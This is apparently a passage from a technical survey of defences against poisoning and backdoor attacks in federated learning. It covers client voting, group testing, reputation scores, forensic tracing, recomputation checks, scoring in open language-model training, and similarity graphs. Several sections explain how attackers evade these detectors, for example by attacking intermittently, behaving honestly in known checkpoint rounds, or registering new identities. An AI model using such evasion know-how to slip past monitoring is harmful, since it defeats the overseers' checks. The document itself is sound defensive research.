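Andreina and colleagues tested the system, BAFFLE, with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST. In each round, ten clients trained and ten validated. One attacker used model replacement to try to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds on CIFAR-10, and one whole class as another on FEMNIST. For comparison, the server also ran the outlier test alone on a small dataset of its own.

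With a quorum of 5 and a history of 10 or 20 models, the clients' vote wrongly rejected 0.7% to 2.9% of clean models on CIFAR-10, while the server alone rejected 11% to 19%. Voting probably helps because validators' false alarms rarely coincide. If ten validators each independently raised a false alarm in 15% of rounds, five or more would do so in the same round only about 1% of the time. On FEMNIST, the clients rejected no clean models, while the server alone rejected up to 22%.

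The miss rate depended heavily on the length of the history. On FEMNIST, with a history of ten models, both the clients and the server missed every poisoned model. They rejected no clean ones either, so the test was too insensitive. With 20 models, they caught every attack. On CIFAR-10, the clients' vote missed no poisoned models with a history of 20, but missed 20% to 60% of them with a history of 30. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results, but someone deploying the system on a new task wouldn't know the right length in advance.

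The paper also tests an adaptive attacker on CIFAR-10, who adjusts the poisoned model until it passes the outlier test on the attacker's own data. The test was repeated with three ways of dividing the data between clients and server. The clients' vote missed 11% of these models in one division and none in the other two. The server alone missed 33% in two of the three. The clients and server voting together missed none. The samples are small, since 11% seems to be one miss in nine. The paper describes no experiment with lying validators, so only the inequality supports the claim of protection against them.

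Even when BAFFLE works perfectly, it only rejects the round and doesn't identify the attacker. A persistent attacker therefore stays enrolled and can stall training by sending updates bad enough to fail the vote. If 10 of 100 clients do this and each round draws ten clients, about two-thirds of rounds are wasted.

### Recovering names from overlapping groups

Group testing can help find the attackers. To find a few infected people among many, a laboratory can mix their samples and test the mixtures. A negative result clears everyone in the mixture. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to federated learning. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups, and each group runs secure aggregation separately, so the server sees one combined model per group. It tests each combined model, uses the results to infer which clients are probably malicious, and excludes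 them.

Suppose six clients form four groups of three:

| Group | Clients |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
| D | 3, 5, 6 |

If A and B fail the test while C and D pass, then C clears clients 2, 4 and 6, and D clears 3, 5 and 6, leaving only client 1. Each client belongs to a different pair of groups, so accurate tests can always identify a single attacker.

With two attackers, this may no longer work. If clients 1 and 2 are malicious, groups A, B and C fail, which leaves clients 1, 2 and 4 as suspects. Any two of them would explain the result. If clients 1 and 6 are malicious, every group fails and no client is cleared. A single wrong test can also make innocent clients suspects. If client 1 is the only attacker but group D fails by mistake, clients 3 and 5 look as guilty as client 1.

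The overlap also costs privacy. Let $u_i$ be client $i$'s update and let A to D stand for the group sums. The server can compute

$$A + B - C - D = 2(u_1 - u_6)$$

because the other four updates cancel. The groups have three members, but the server can isolate a combination of only two updates. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove the general rule that the protection equals that of secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums. This guarantee covers only the group sums. In the example, if the server then obtained the sum of the same updates from clients 2 to 6, it could subtract this from $(A+B+C+D)/2$ and recover client 1's update exactly.

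In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, with $r = 4$. Ordinary secure aggregation would have hidden each update among all 15. The design was meant for at most five attackers, because with more, the chance that every group contains an attacker exceeds 20%. In a larger test, 30 clients formed 12 groups of six, with $r = 6$ and a limit of eight attackers. Groups of one would give the server every client's update, while a single group of all clients would not show which ones were attackers.

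The server tested the groups in one round, using 100 labelled examples of its own. For each group, it measured the combined model's performance and summarised the final layer's weights as a single number, then clustered the groups on these two values. It treated the best-performing cluster as clean and all other groups as contaminated. Since the method works with any test, clients could vote on each group's model instead, and the server would need no data.

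Because tests can be wrong, the real decoder uses all the results together to calculate how likely each client is to be malicious. It uses an assumed error rate of 5% per test and estimates the number of attackers from how many groups pass. One version flags as many clients as the estimated number of attackers, starting with the most suspicious. The other flags every client whose likelihood of being malicious is above a threshold.

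In one experiment, five of the 15 clients relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, or melanomas as harmless moles in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs. The table gives the percentage of horses or melanomas that the final model misclassified as the attackers intended, followed by the model's overall accuracy, also as a percentage. RFA is a robust aggregation rule that works under secure aggregation but does not identify attackers.

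| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ISIC2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 / 78.1 | 38.7 / 60.3 |
| RFA | 25.2 / 79.7 | 38.5 / 61.7 |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6 / 79.5 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3 / 76.5 | 17.7 / 54.9 |
| Removing exactly the attackers | 3.7 / 80.5 | 20.0 / 61.0 |

The threshold version nearly eliminated the attack on CIFAR-10, but the server also excluded honest clients, which left overall accuracy lower than with no defence. The journal version, *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025), reports a combined measure of missed attackers and false accusations for attacks of this kind, averaged over different numbers of attackers. This measure corresponds to two or three misjudged clients out of 15 when FedGT flags the estimated number of attackers, and three to six when it uses the threshold.

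On ISIC2019, the threshold version suppressed the attack better than removing all the attackers and no one else. Some honest clients had unusual data that also pushed the model towards calling melanomas moles, and FedGT removed some of them too. Even with no attackers present, FedGT reduced this error from 26% to 16%. FedGT therefore flags clients whose contributions seem to harm the model, whether or not they are malicious.

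FedGT suits small consortia. The computation needed for exact decoding grows exponentially with the number of tests, and Xhemrishi and colleagues restrict their claims to fewer than 50 clients. They mainly consider attackers who corrupt their data before training and leave it corrupted. An attacker who knew when the test round was coming could behave honestly in that round and avoid detection.

### Using history and clients' own reports

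When the server draws clients at random, each round already tests a different group. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, by Pejó and Biczók (2020), uses this variation to score participants from the merged models over many rounds. A lone attacker scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average with five participants, but only 1.4 to 5 points below it with 100. The method can't separate clients who all take part in every round, as hospitals in a consortium usually do.

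*SMTFL* (2025) deliberately puts clients in groups of three. The server gives all three the same score, based on how their combined update affects the model, and can split them up in later rounds to narrow down the suspects. Until then, honest clients are blamed along with any attacker in their group.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, avoid small groups altogether. Each client knows its own update, so it can subtract it from the merged model and measure how well the rest performs on a shared test set. A client's score depends on the reports of all the others. (The full formula adds a comparison using each client's update alone, then rescales.)

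Suppose client C is malicious. The model is 60% accurate without A's update, 60% without B's, and 90% without C's. Each client reports the accuracy without its own update, and its score is the average of the other two clients' reports. A and B therefore score 75%, while C scores 60% and ranks last. But if C falsely reports 30% instead of 90%, A and B drop to 45% and C ranks first.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call the score resistant to manipulation because a client's own report does not enter its own sum, though they acknowledge that the report can lower everyone else's score. This weakness is more serious than they suggest, because each client's unscaled score is the total of all reports minus its own, so a client can always improve its rank by reporting a lower number. They propose a median as one remedy, but it would tend to discard the single high report that sets a lone attacker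 apart. In their detection test, one of nine clients trained on wrong labels but apparently reported truthfully. That client ranked last more often under this score than under two simpler scores that also work with secure aggregation.

In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found that both poisoned updates and the choice of aggregation rule can also substantially distort scores like these.

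### Checking hidden updates with cryptography

Cryptography can also let machines test single updates without revealing them to anyone. In *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), each client splits its update into random shares and sends them to several machines. The number 7 might become 52 and −45, and neither share reveals anything on its own. Clients split their validation data in the same way. Together, the machines can calculate how accurate one client's model is on another client's data without seeing either. This is close to what FedReview's reviewers do, but with the updates hidden.

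SLVR uses the results to weight the updates. The machines could presumably also reveal which client scored badly while keeping its update secret. The scheme works only if more than half of the machines are honest, so clients must trust a majority of them instead of a single server. Choi and colleagues report up to 50% better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks.

Alternatively, each client can supply a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update obeys a rule, without revealing the update. A failed proof exposes the client that sent it. However, as Choi and colleagues point out, most such schemes support only simple rules, such as a limit on the size of an update, and a careful attacker can stay within the limit. Cheating may also disrupt the round. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an earlier protocol, ACORN-detect, in which the server can detect that a client cheated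 but may then be unable to complete the aggregation.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to check the aggregator instead. Its protocol excludes updates whose direction is unusual, and anyone can verify, without seeing the individual updates, that the aggregator applied this rule correctly. This protects clients from an aggregator that excludes them arbitrarily, but the rule can still exclude an honest client with unusual data.

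## How do verdicts from many rounds lead to a ban?

A single rejection is weak evidence of an attack, but a persistent attacker gets a new verdict in each round it joins, and the server can add these verdicts up.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a vote flags attackers 80% of the time and honest clients 5% of the time. The usual way to combine such verdicts is with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. Each flag adds $\ln(0.8/0.05) \approx 2.77$, and each pass adds $\ln(0.2/0.95) \approx -1.56$. If 20% of clients are attackers, a client with no record starts at $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$. After three flags in four rounds, it has reached

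$$-1.39 + 3 \times 2.77 - 1.56 \approx 5.4$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 99.5%. One flag alone would give 80%.

This calculation treats every verdict as independent evidence, which is often wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 clients are honest and all clients take part in every round. A false positive rate of 5% then means four wrong flags per round. These might be spread evenly over the honest clients, or they might all fall on the same five, whose unusual data draw a flag 80% of the time. Voting can't separate those five from the 20 attackers. The true probability of guilt for a client with three flags in four rounds is then 20 out of 25, or 80%, and further rounds won't raise it.

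Evidence also builds up slowly if the server selects a small fraction of clients each round. Collecting four verdicts on one client takes about 40 rounds if the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round, and about 4,000 rounds if it selects 10 of 10,000.

Attackers can also pause between attacks. A client that attacks in 40% of its rounds is flagged in 35% of all its rounds, and at that rate its log-odds of being an attacker fall slightly on average, so the server rates it as increasingly likely to be honest. The server could instead compare the client's record with the 5% flag rate expected of honest clients, since 14 flags in 40 rounds is far more than the expected two. But this test would also misclassify the five honest clients with unusual data as attackers.

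Finally, an attacker who can register under a new name goes straight back to −1.39.

### Comparing a client with its own past

An honest client with unusual data may disagree with everyone else, but its updates should still be consistent with its own earlier ones. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, built their defence on this idea. The server predicts each client's update from its previous one:

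$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^{t-1}$ is client $i$'s last update, and $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the shared model since then. The matrix $\hat H^t$ estimates how gradients change as the model changes. The server derives it from the last ten rounds and uses the same estimate for all clients.

The server then measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates. It scales these distances so that they add up to one across all clients, and averages each client's values over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. If a statistical test finds more than one cluster among the scores, the server splits the clients into two groups and removes the group with the higher average. This method doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold, but one mistake can remove many clients at once.

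In the original tests, 28% of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. On FEMNIST, with 300 clients, FLDetector caught all attackers in each of 16 combinations of attack and aggregation rule. It flagged no honest clients in 12 of these tests, but in the worst one it flagged 20% of them, or about 43 clients. On CIFAR-10, an untargeted attack cut accuracy under the median rule from 65.8% to 27.8%. After FLDetector removed the attackers and training restarted, accuracy reached 65.9%.

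*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports far worse results for FLDetector, although the two papers share an author. In its experiments, 20% of clients were malicious and all clients again took part in each round. The table gives the percentage of honest clients that FLDetector flagged, then the percentage of attackers it missed. In the edge attack, malicious clients add mislabelled examples from an unusual source to their training data.

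| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling backdoor | 54 / 85 | 14 / 10 | 4 / 5 |
| A little is enough | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Edge | 80 / 100 | 56 / 80 | 80 / 100 |

Jia and colleagues point out that a client can poison its data and then follow the training procedure exactly. Its updates are then as consistent as an honest client's, so FLDetector has no inconsistency to detect. This applies to the edge attack. It probably also applies to the scaling attack in their tests, which used a scaling factor of 1 and so left the update unchanged. The original tests used a factor of 100.

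Against the "a little is enough" attack, FLDetector flagged every honest client and no attackers. The attackers' updates must have been more predictable than the honest ones. Zhang and colleagues had reported good results against this attack, so FLDetector's success seems to depend on details of the training set-up. One such detail may be the number of gradient steps each client takes per round, since the prediction formula assumes only one. Their proof that attackers get higher suspicion scores on average also covers only a simple case, in which all clients have similarly distributed data and attackers reverse their updates.

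### Keeping a reputation score

Many systems keep a reputation score that rises after good rounds and falls after bad ones. An early example is *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019). The organiser of a training task counts each worker's good and bad rounds and converts the counts into belief $b$, distrust $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to one. The worker's reputation is $b + \gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. A worker with no record has $u = 1$, so its reputation starts at $\gamma$.

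Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, designed a reputation system for training without a server. Each node exchanges models with its neighbours and rates them on four measures. Two concern the model: how similar it is to the node's own, and what share of its parameters changed. The others are how late the model arrived and how many messages the neighbour sent. The node combines these into a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, then adds the neighbour's history:

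$$R_t = \sum_{r<t} \omega_r R_r + \omega_t s_t$$

The weights $\omega$ determine how much each past round still counts. If other nodes have sent their own ratings of the same neighbour, the node mixes in their average $F$, which makes the reputation partly a peer vote:

$$R_t \leftarrow \eta R_t + (1-\eta)F$$

If the result is below a threshold, the node discards the neighbour's model. Otherwise it weights the model in proportion to the reputation. The neighbour stays connected and can recover by behaving well. Nodes also don't ban neighbours jointly, so one node may discard a model that another accepts.

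Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested RepuNet with up to 25 nodes against poisoned models, deliberate delays and floods of messages. They report F1 scores above 95% on MNIST and about 76% on CIFAR-10. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate. If the two were equal on CIFAR-10, RepuNet would have missed about one attacker in four, and about one in four of its accusations would have been wrong. The design does not cover Sybil identities.

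Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, use a server that scores each client in three ways:

- Consistency is a running average of how closely the client's updates point in the same direction as its own past ones. The old value has a weight of 0.7 and the new comparison 0.3.
- Normality depends on the update's distance from the round's average. The score is 1 up to a set distance and then falls exponentially.
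- Reliability combines how often the client takes part with how steady its response times are.

The server weights the three scores according to how well each one currently separates trusted from suspicious clients. Every client starts with a reputation of 0.5. It gains 0.05 for a round of good behaviour and loses 0.15 for a suspicious one, so trust is easier to lose than to build. The server compares the result with a moving threshold:

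$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{convergence} - 0.5 \times \text{share of suspicious clients}$$

A client at or above $\Theta$ takes part fully. Between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$ it has less influence, and below $\Theta/2$ the server leaves its update out. The threshold rises as the model converges, when honest updates should vary less. It falls when many clients look suspicious, so that the server doesn't exclude too many. If 20% of clients look suspicious, for example, the threshold drops by 0.1. A drawback is that a large coordinated attack makes the rule more lenient.

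Younesi and colleagues simulated 100 clients, about 20 of them malicious, and selected ten in each of 200 rounds. For an attack that alternated between honest and harmful updates, they report F1 scores after training of 0.92 on MNIST, 0.89 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.79 on CIFAR-10. For the "a little is enough" attack, the scores were 0.86, 0.23 and 0.29.

The paper describes these figures as detection quality, which is doubtful because it also reports F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.96 when there are no attackers to detect. A separate comparison gives detection scores for the plain average, which flags nobody. The F1 scores may instead measure how well the final model classifies images.

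When clients sent random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.2% with 5% attackers to 85.1% with 30%. Without the graded weights that reduce suspicious clients' influence, accuracy with 30% attackers was 76.7%. In this test, those weights mattered more than any other part of the system.

A client's reputation can only be as accurate as the verdicts behind it. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) shows this by simulating reputations from the true and false positive rates of different detectors. With Multi-Krum, the average reputation of honest clients ended up 0.68 higher than that of malicious clients, which was close to zero. With another scheme, AutoDFL, attackers kept reputations of up to about 0.85 under non-IID data.

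Scoring errors may also reinforce themselves if the score controls who takes part. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), tested on 1,000 nodes across three cloud providers, uses a single reputation score to govern participant selection, update weights and model validation. An honest participant whose score is wrongly low may then get fewer chances to raise it.

### Attackers that stop and resume

If good behaviour restores a reputation, an attacker can alternate between helping and harming. The attackers in the FLARE test behaved honestly in 70% of rounds and attacked in 30%. Even if the server recognised every attack and never raised a false alarm, an attacker's reputation would change by only

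$$0.7 \times 0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.15 = -0.01$$

per round on average. With the threshold at its base value, it takes 25 such rounds to fall from 0.5 to the exclusion line of 0.25. Since the server selects ten of 100 clients at a time, this takes about 250 rounds of training, and the experiment lasted only 200. If the server missed one attack in five, the attacker's reputation would rise slightly.

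Under this rule, any client that looks suspicious in fewer than a quarter of its rounds gains reputation over time, and any client above that rate loses reputation. A larger penalty would catch more occasional attackers, but it would also push out more honest clients with unusual data. FLARE's memory may be even shorter than this calculation suggests, because in the published pseudocode the server recalculates the three-part score for each client it selects and replaces the running total with the result.

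Two older systems show roughly how long a malicious participant's reputation takes to fall. In *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023), 20% of clients were malicious, and their reputations on MNIST reached zero within 100 rounds, after which auditors excluded them. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) includes a participant that behaved well until epoch 100 and then turned malicious. Its reputation dropped quickly at first but took until about epoch 260 to settle at the level of the other malicious participants.

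The co-utility system gives newcomers a reputation of zero, so a banned attacker gains little by returning under a new name. This disadvantages honest newcomers, who have to build their reputation from the same level as known attackers. Even after the system had stabilised, about one in five of the updates it discarded was good.

### Tracing the culprits afterwards

A backdoor may come to light only when someone notices a strange error in the finished model. FLForensics, the method that Jia and colleagues propose, starts from that error and works backwards. During training, the server saves the model and all clients' updates at regular check points, every ten rounds by default. Later, someone finds an input $x$ that the model wrongly classifies as $y$. The server then calculates how far each client pushed the model towards this mistake:

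$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum covers the checkpoints at which client $i$ took part. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction that increases the loss for the wrong answer $y$, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. If a client's update $g_t^{(i)}$ points the opposite way, the update made the wrong answer more likely, and the client's score increases.

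Some honest clients also get high scores. If the model mistakes a marked picture of a car for a bird, a client with thousands of real bird photographs may score high because it has made the model slightly more likely to answer "bird" for any input. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, using a random input without the attacker's trigger. The client with many bird photographs should score high on both inputs, whereas an attacker should score high only on the input with the trigger.

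The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats every group with a positive average $s$ as suspect. It then compares each suspect group's ratio of $s'$ to $s$ with the ratio for all suspects together. Suppose 20 attackers average $s = 10$ and $s' = 1$, while 10 bird owners average 6 on both. The overall ratio is $80/260 \approx 0.31$. The server accuses the attackers because their ratio, 0.1, is below the overall ratio, and clears the bird owners because theirs, 1, is above it.

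Because the cut-off is an average, at least one suspect group always falls at or below it. The server will therefore flag someone as an attacker even if no attack caused the error. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an input that the attacker targeted. They suggest first checking whether both scores are similar in every suspect group, in which case the error is probably not an attack.

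Tests of the method used four image datasets and one of tweets, mostly with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. The method wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients and usually caught every attacker, with a worst miss rate of 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, it flagged no honest clients, but using only the first score wrongly flagged more than 10% of them. With 40% of clients malicious, it missed 5% of attackers and still flagged no honest clients.

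Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who stop and resume. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The last column is the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| When attackers attack | Honest clients accused | Attackers missed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Every 2 rounds | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Every 5 rounds | 0 | 0 | 73 |
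| Every 10 rounds | 12.5 | 0 | 12 |
| At random, 50% of rounds | 1.3 | 10 | 55 |
| At random, 20% of rounds | 1.3 | 35 | 20 |

They conclude that attackers must choose between being effective and staying hidden. The results for attacks at random intervals support this better than those for attacks at fixed intervals. The fixed intervals were two, five and ten rounds, which all divide evenly into the ten rounds between the server's saved updates. If both schedules started together, every round the server saved was one with an attack. An attacker who knew the schedule could behave honestly in those rounds and leave no harmful updates in the record. Choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping them secret would make this harder.

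FLForensics has an advantage over a running vote because it links a client to a specific harm that has already occurred. But it requires the server to keep each client's updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

Identifying the attackers also doesn't repair the model. The server can exclude them and retrain from the beginning, but honest clients must repeat all their work. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by having the server estimate most of the remaining clients' updates from stored history. Clients compute updates themselves only in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and when an estimate looks abnormal. In one test on MNIST, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that always worked. Full retraining and FedRecover both cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% and reached the same overall accuracy, but FedRecover required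 88% less work from clients on average. Cao and colleagues report that recovery still works when the detector has missed some attackers or removed some honest clients.

### Proof by recomputation

Every verdict so far has been a judgement about whether an update looks harmful. If the training data are public, participants can instead check whether a peer did its assigned work. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) uses this check in a protocol called Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, or BTARD. "Byzantine" participants are ones that may behave arbitrarily, and all-reduce is a method for averaging vectors without a central server.

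Each step works as follows:

1. A public random number determines which examples each peer must use, so anyone can reproduce its gradient.
2. Each peer computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that commits the peer to its answer.
3. The peers average their gradients, with each peer responsible for one part of the vector. A clipping rule limits the pull of extreme values.
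4. The peers jointly generate another random number, which nobody can predict or control. It selects validators and the peers they must check.
5. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient. If the result doesn't match the hash, the validator accuses the target.
6. After an accusation, all peers repeat the calculation. If the accusation is correct, they ban the target. If it is false, they ban the accuser.

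No one has to weigh opinions or trust the validator. A malicious validator can ignore an accomplice's cheating, but if it falsely accuses an honest peer, it gets banned itself. The peers use a similar random check to make sure nobody falsified the averaging.

Recomputation can't settle some disputes, such as whether a peer failed to send data on time. In these cases, any peer can remove another if it also leaves. An honest peer would do this only to a real offender, so each removal eliminates at least one attacker and at most one honest peer. If seven of 16 peers are malicious and one peer from each side leaves, six of the remaining 14 are malicious, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

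Gorbunov and colleagues tested this extreme case, with seven attackers among 16 peers, by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step, using one of six methods. Attackers serving as validators never accused anyone. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With the stronger clipping setting, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except "a little is enough", which required two.

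Stopping and resuming helps an attacker much less here. With one validator drawn uniformly from the 16 peers, an honest validator initially checks any given attacker about once in 27 steps. An attacker that cheats in only one step out of ten survives about ten times as long, but takes about as many harmful steps before someone catches it. Honest steps in between don't offset an offence, because one proven offence is enough for a ban. In the experiments, periodic attacks made no significant difference.

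The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers. Some attacks sharply worsened the model before the bans took effect, but recovery took much less time than retraining it to the same point would have.

To limit Sybil identities, newcomers must compute correct gradients for many consecutive rounds before their work counts. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power rather than the number of identities it registers.

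The protocol doesn't suit hospitals or phones, whose data must stay private. It also verifies only that a peer followed the procedure. If someone has poisoned the public dataset, honest peers will compute harmful gradients correctly and pass every check.

### Scoring contributors in open language-model training

Some recent projects let anyone on the internet help train a language model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which scores and pays these contributors through a blockchain called Bittensor. Unlike BTARD, Gauntlet doesn't require contributors to perform an exact calculation, so they may use more data or better settings than the standard script if this improves their updates.

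A validator tests an update by applying a small part of it to the model and measuring how much the loss falls on random training data:

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta)$$

This resembles FedReview's test, but with one scorer instead of a panel. The scores vary widely from round to round, and the validator has time to test only five contributors per round. It therefore ranks those five and updates their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. This way, a contributor's rating can build up from occasional comparisons with different contributors.

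A contributor might also copy someone else's update or submit the same one under several names. To discourage this, the system assigns each contributor its own data in every round. A contributor that really trained on its assigned data should improve the model more on those data than on random data. The validator keeps a running average of this comparison:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_{\text{random}})$$

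$\mu$ stays near zero for a contributor that ignores its assignment. The validator also checks a larger group for lateness, wrong formats and outdated models, which takes little compute. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

A contributor's final score is $\mu$ times its long-term rating. Only the 15 contributors with the highest scores enter the average, all with equal weight. Exclusion therefore depends on rank, so an honest contributor in sixteenth place has no more influence on the model than an attacker in last place. Either can return if its score rises into the top 15. Each contributor's payment rises with the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score, which encourages people to run one strong contributor instead of many weak ones.

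Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. On three standard language tests, the model scored within half a percentage point of a conventionally trained one. This result shows that open training can work, but it doesn't measure how well Gauntlet catches attackers. Nobody knew which contributors were malicious, and the paper gives no detection rates. The ratings quickly separated the contributors in the controlled simulation, but there were only three: a normal one, one that processed twice as much data, and one whose model was three steps out of date.

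Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single extreme update could do damage before the attacker's score falls. The system limits this damage by scaling all updates to the same size before averaging them. Like FedReview's test, the loss score could miss a backdoor.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large, with 72 billion parameters. There, a contributor gets a negative score if its update improves the model more on random data than on its assigned data.

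## How does a server turn participants into a graph?

Most of the methods so far judge each client separately, by testing its update or comparing it with the client's past updates. Some signs of an attack appear only when the server compares clients with each other. For example, two updates may look ordinary but be nearly identical, which would be odd if they came from hospitals with different patients. A graph lets the server record such relations and analyse them together.

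### Nodes, edges and weights

Each node in a client graph represents a client. An edge joins two clients that have something in common, and its weight is the strength of that relation. The server can store the graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between clients $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge. A node's degree is its number of edges. A node can also have features, which are numbers that describe the client.

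Edges most often record how similar two updates are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so scaling up an attacker's update tenfold doesn't change it. Some methods therefore use the distance between the updates or the difference in their lengths instead.

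Edges can also record other relations:

- **Joint presence:** two clients took part in the same round. If that round produced a bad model, both are suspects.
- **Votes:** one client voted for or against another's update. These edges have a direction.
- **Network links:** two clients exchange models directly, as in RepuNet, where there is no server.

Node features might include the length of the update, the loss it produces on test data, or the client's history, such as a reputation score. A full update can have millions of entries, so the server usually compresses it to a few numbers.

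The server can't draw similarity edges under secure aggregation. Even without it, the server needs a recent update from both clients to draw an edge between them. If the server samples 10 of 200 clients per round, a given pair is selected together only about once in 440 rounds. In a consortium of hospitals that all take part every time, the server gets a complete graph in each round.

### A six-client example

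Suppose clients 1 to 4 are honest, and clients 5 and 6 are attackers with the same goal. Their updates have these cosine similarities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| **2** | 0.62 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| **3** | 0.55 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| **4** | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| **5** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.95 |
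| **6** | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1 |

The server draws an edge wherever the similarity exceeds a cut-off. At 0.5, the honest clients are all connected to each other, and the attackers form a separate pair:

```
1 --- 2
| \ / |
|  X  |        5 --- 6
| / \ |
4 --- 3
```

At 0.8, only the attackers' edge is left:

```
1     2

               5 --- 6

4     3
```

Both graphs represent the same updates. In the first, the attackers look like a small group on the edge of the community. In the second, they are the only community, and every honest client looks isolated. Excluding the clients with the fewest neighbours would remove both attackers from the first graph and all four honest clients from the second.

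### Are attackers outliers or too much alike?

Many defences assume that attackers are outliers. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) simplifies each client's weights to a string of letters, builds a graph from the similarities between clients and looks for clusters. If it finds more than one, it divides the clients into two groups and flags the smaller. *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for federated language models, compares part of each update with a reference built from past rounds. If the clients fall into two groups, it keeps the group that deviates less from the reference.

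Other defences assume that attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do. Honest clients have different data, so their updates should vary, whereas attackers who share a goal may send nearly the same update. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) always divides the updates into two clusters and marks the one whose members are more similar, whatever its size. It then compares each client with its own past, groups the clients by the result, and flags the smaller group, so it also assumes that attackers are a minority.

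They describe removing the updates that both tests flag, but their pseudocode keeps only clients that pass both tests, so failing either is enough for removal. The difference matters because the first test always flags one of the two clusters, even when nobody is attacking.

Which assumption holds depends on the attack:

| Attack | Distance from honest updates | Similarity among attackers | Assumption that fits |
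|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Large | Low | Outliers |
| All attackers send the same extreme vector | Large | Nearly identical | Both |
| Mimicking one honest client | Small | Nearly identical | Too much alike |
| "A little is enough" | Small | Nearly identical | Too much alike |
| Shared backdoor, diverse honest data | Varies | Often high | Too much alike |
| One careful attacker | Small | No partner | Neither |

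Honest clients can also be very similar. *Learning to Collaborate Over Graphs* (2025) points out that when clients' data differ, the similarity graph tends to split into several groups. Two children's hospitals in a consortium of general hospitals might form a close pair because they both treat children. A server that looks for outliers may flag them because they are in the minority, and one that looks for excessive similarity may flag them as colluders.

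A server can also use a separate test for each kind of attacker. Mármol Campos and colleagues describe an earlier defence, MAB-RFL, that uses a similarity graph to find Sybil identities and ordinary clustering to find other attackers.

### FedCut: finding groups of colluders

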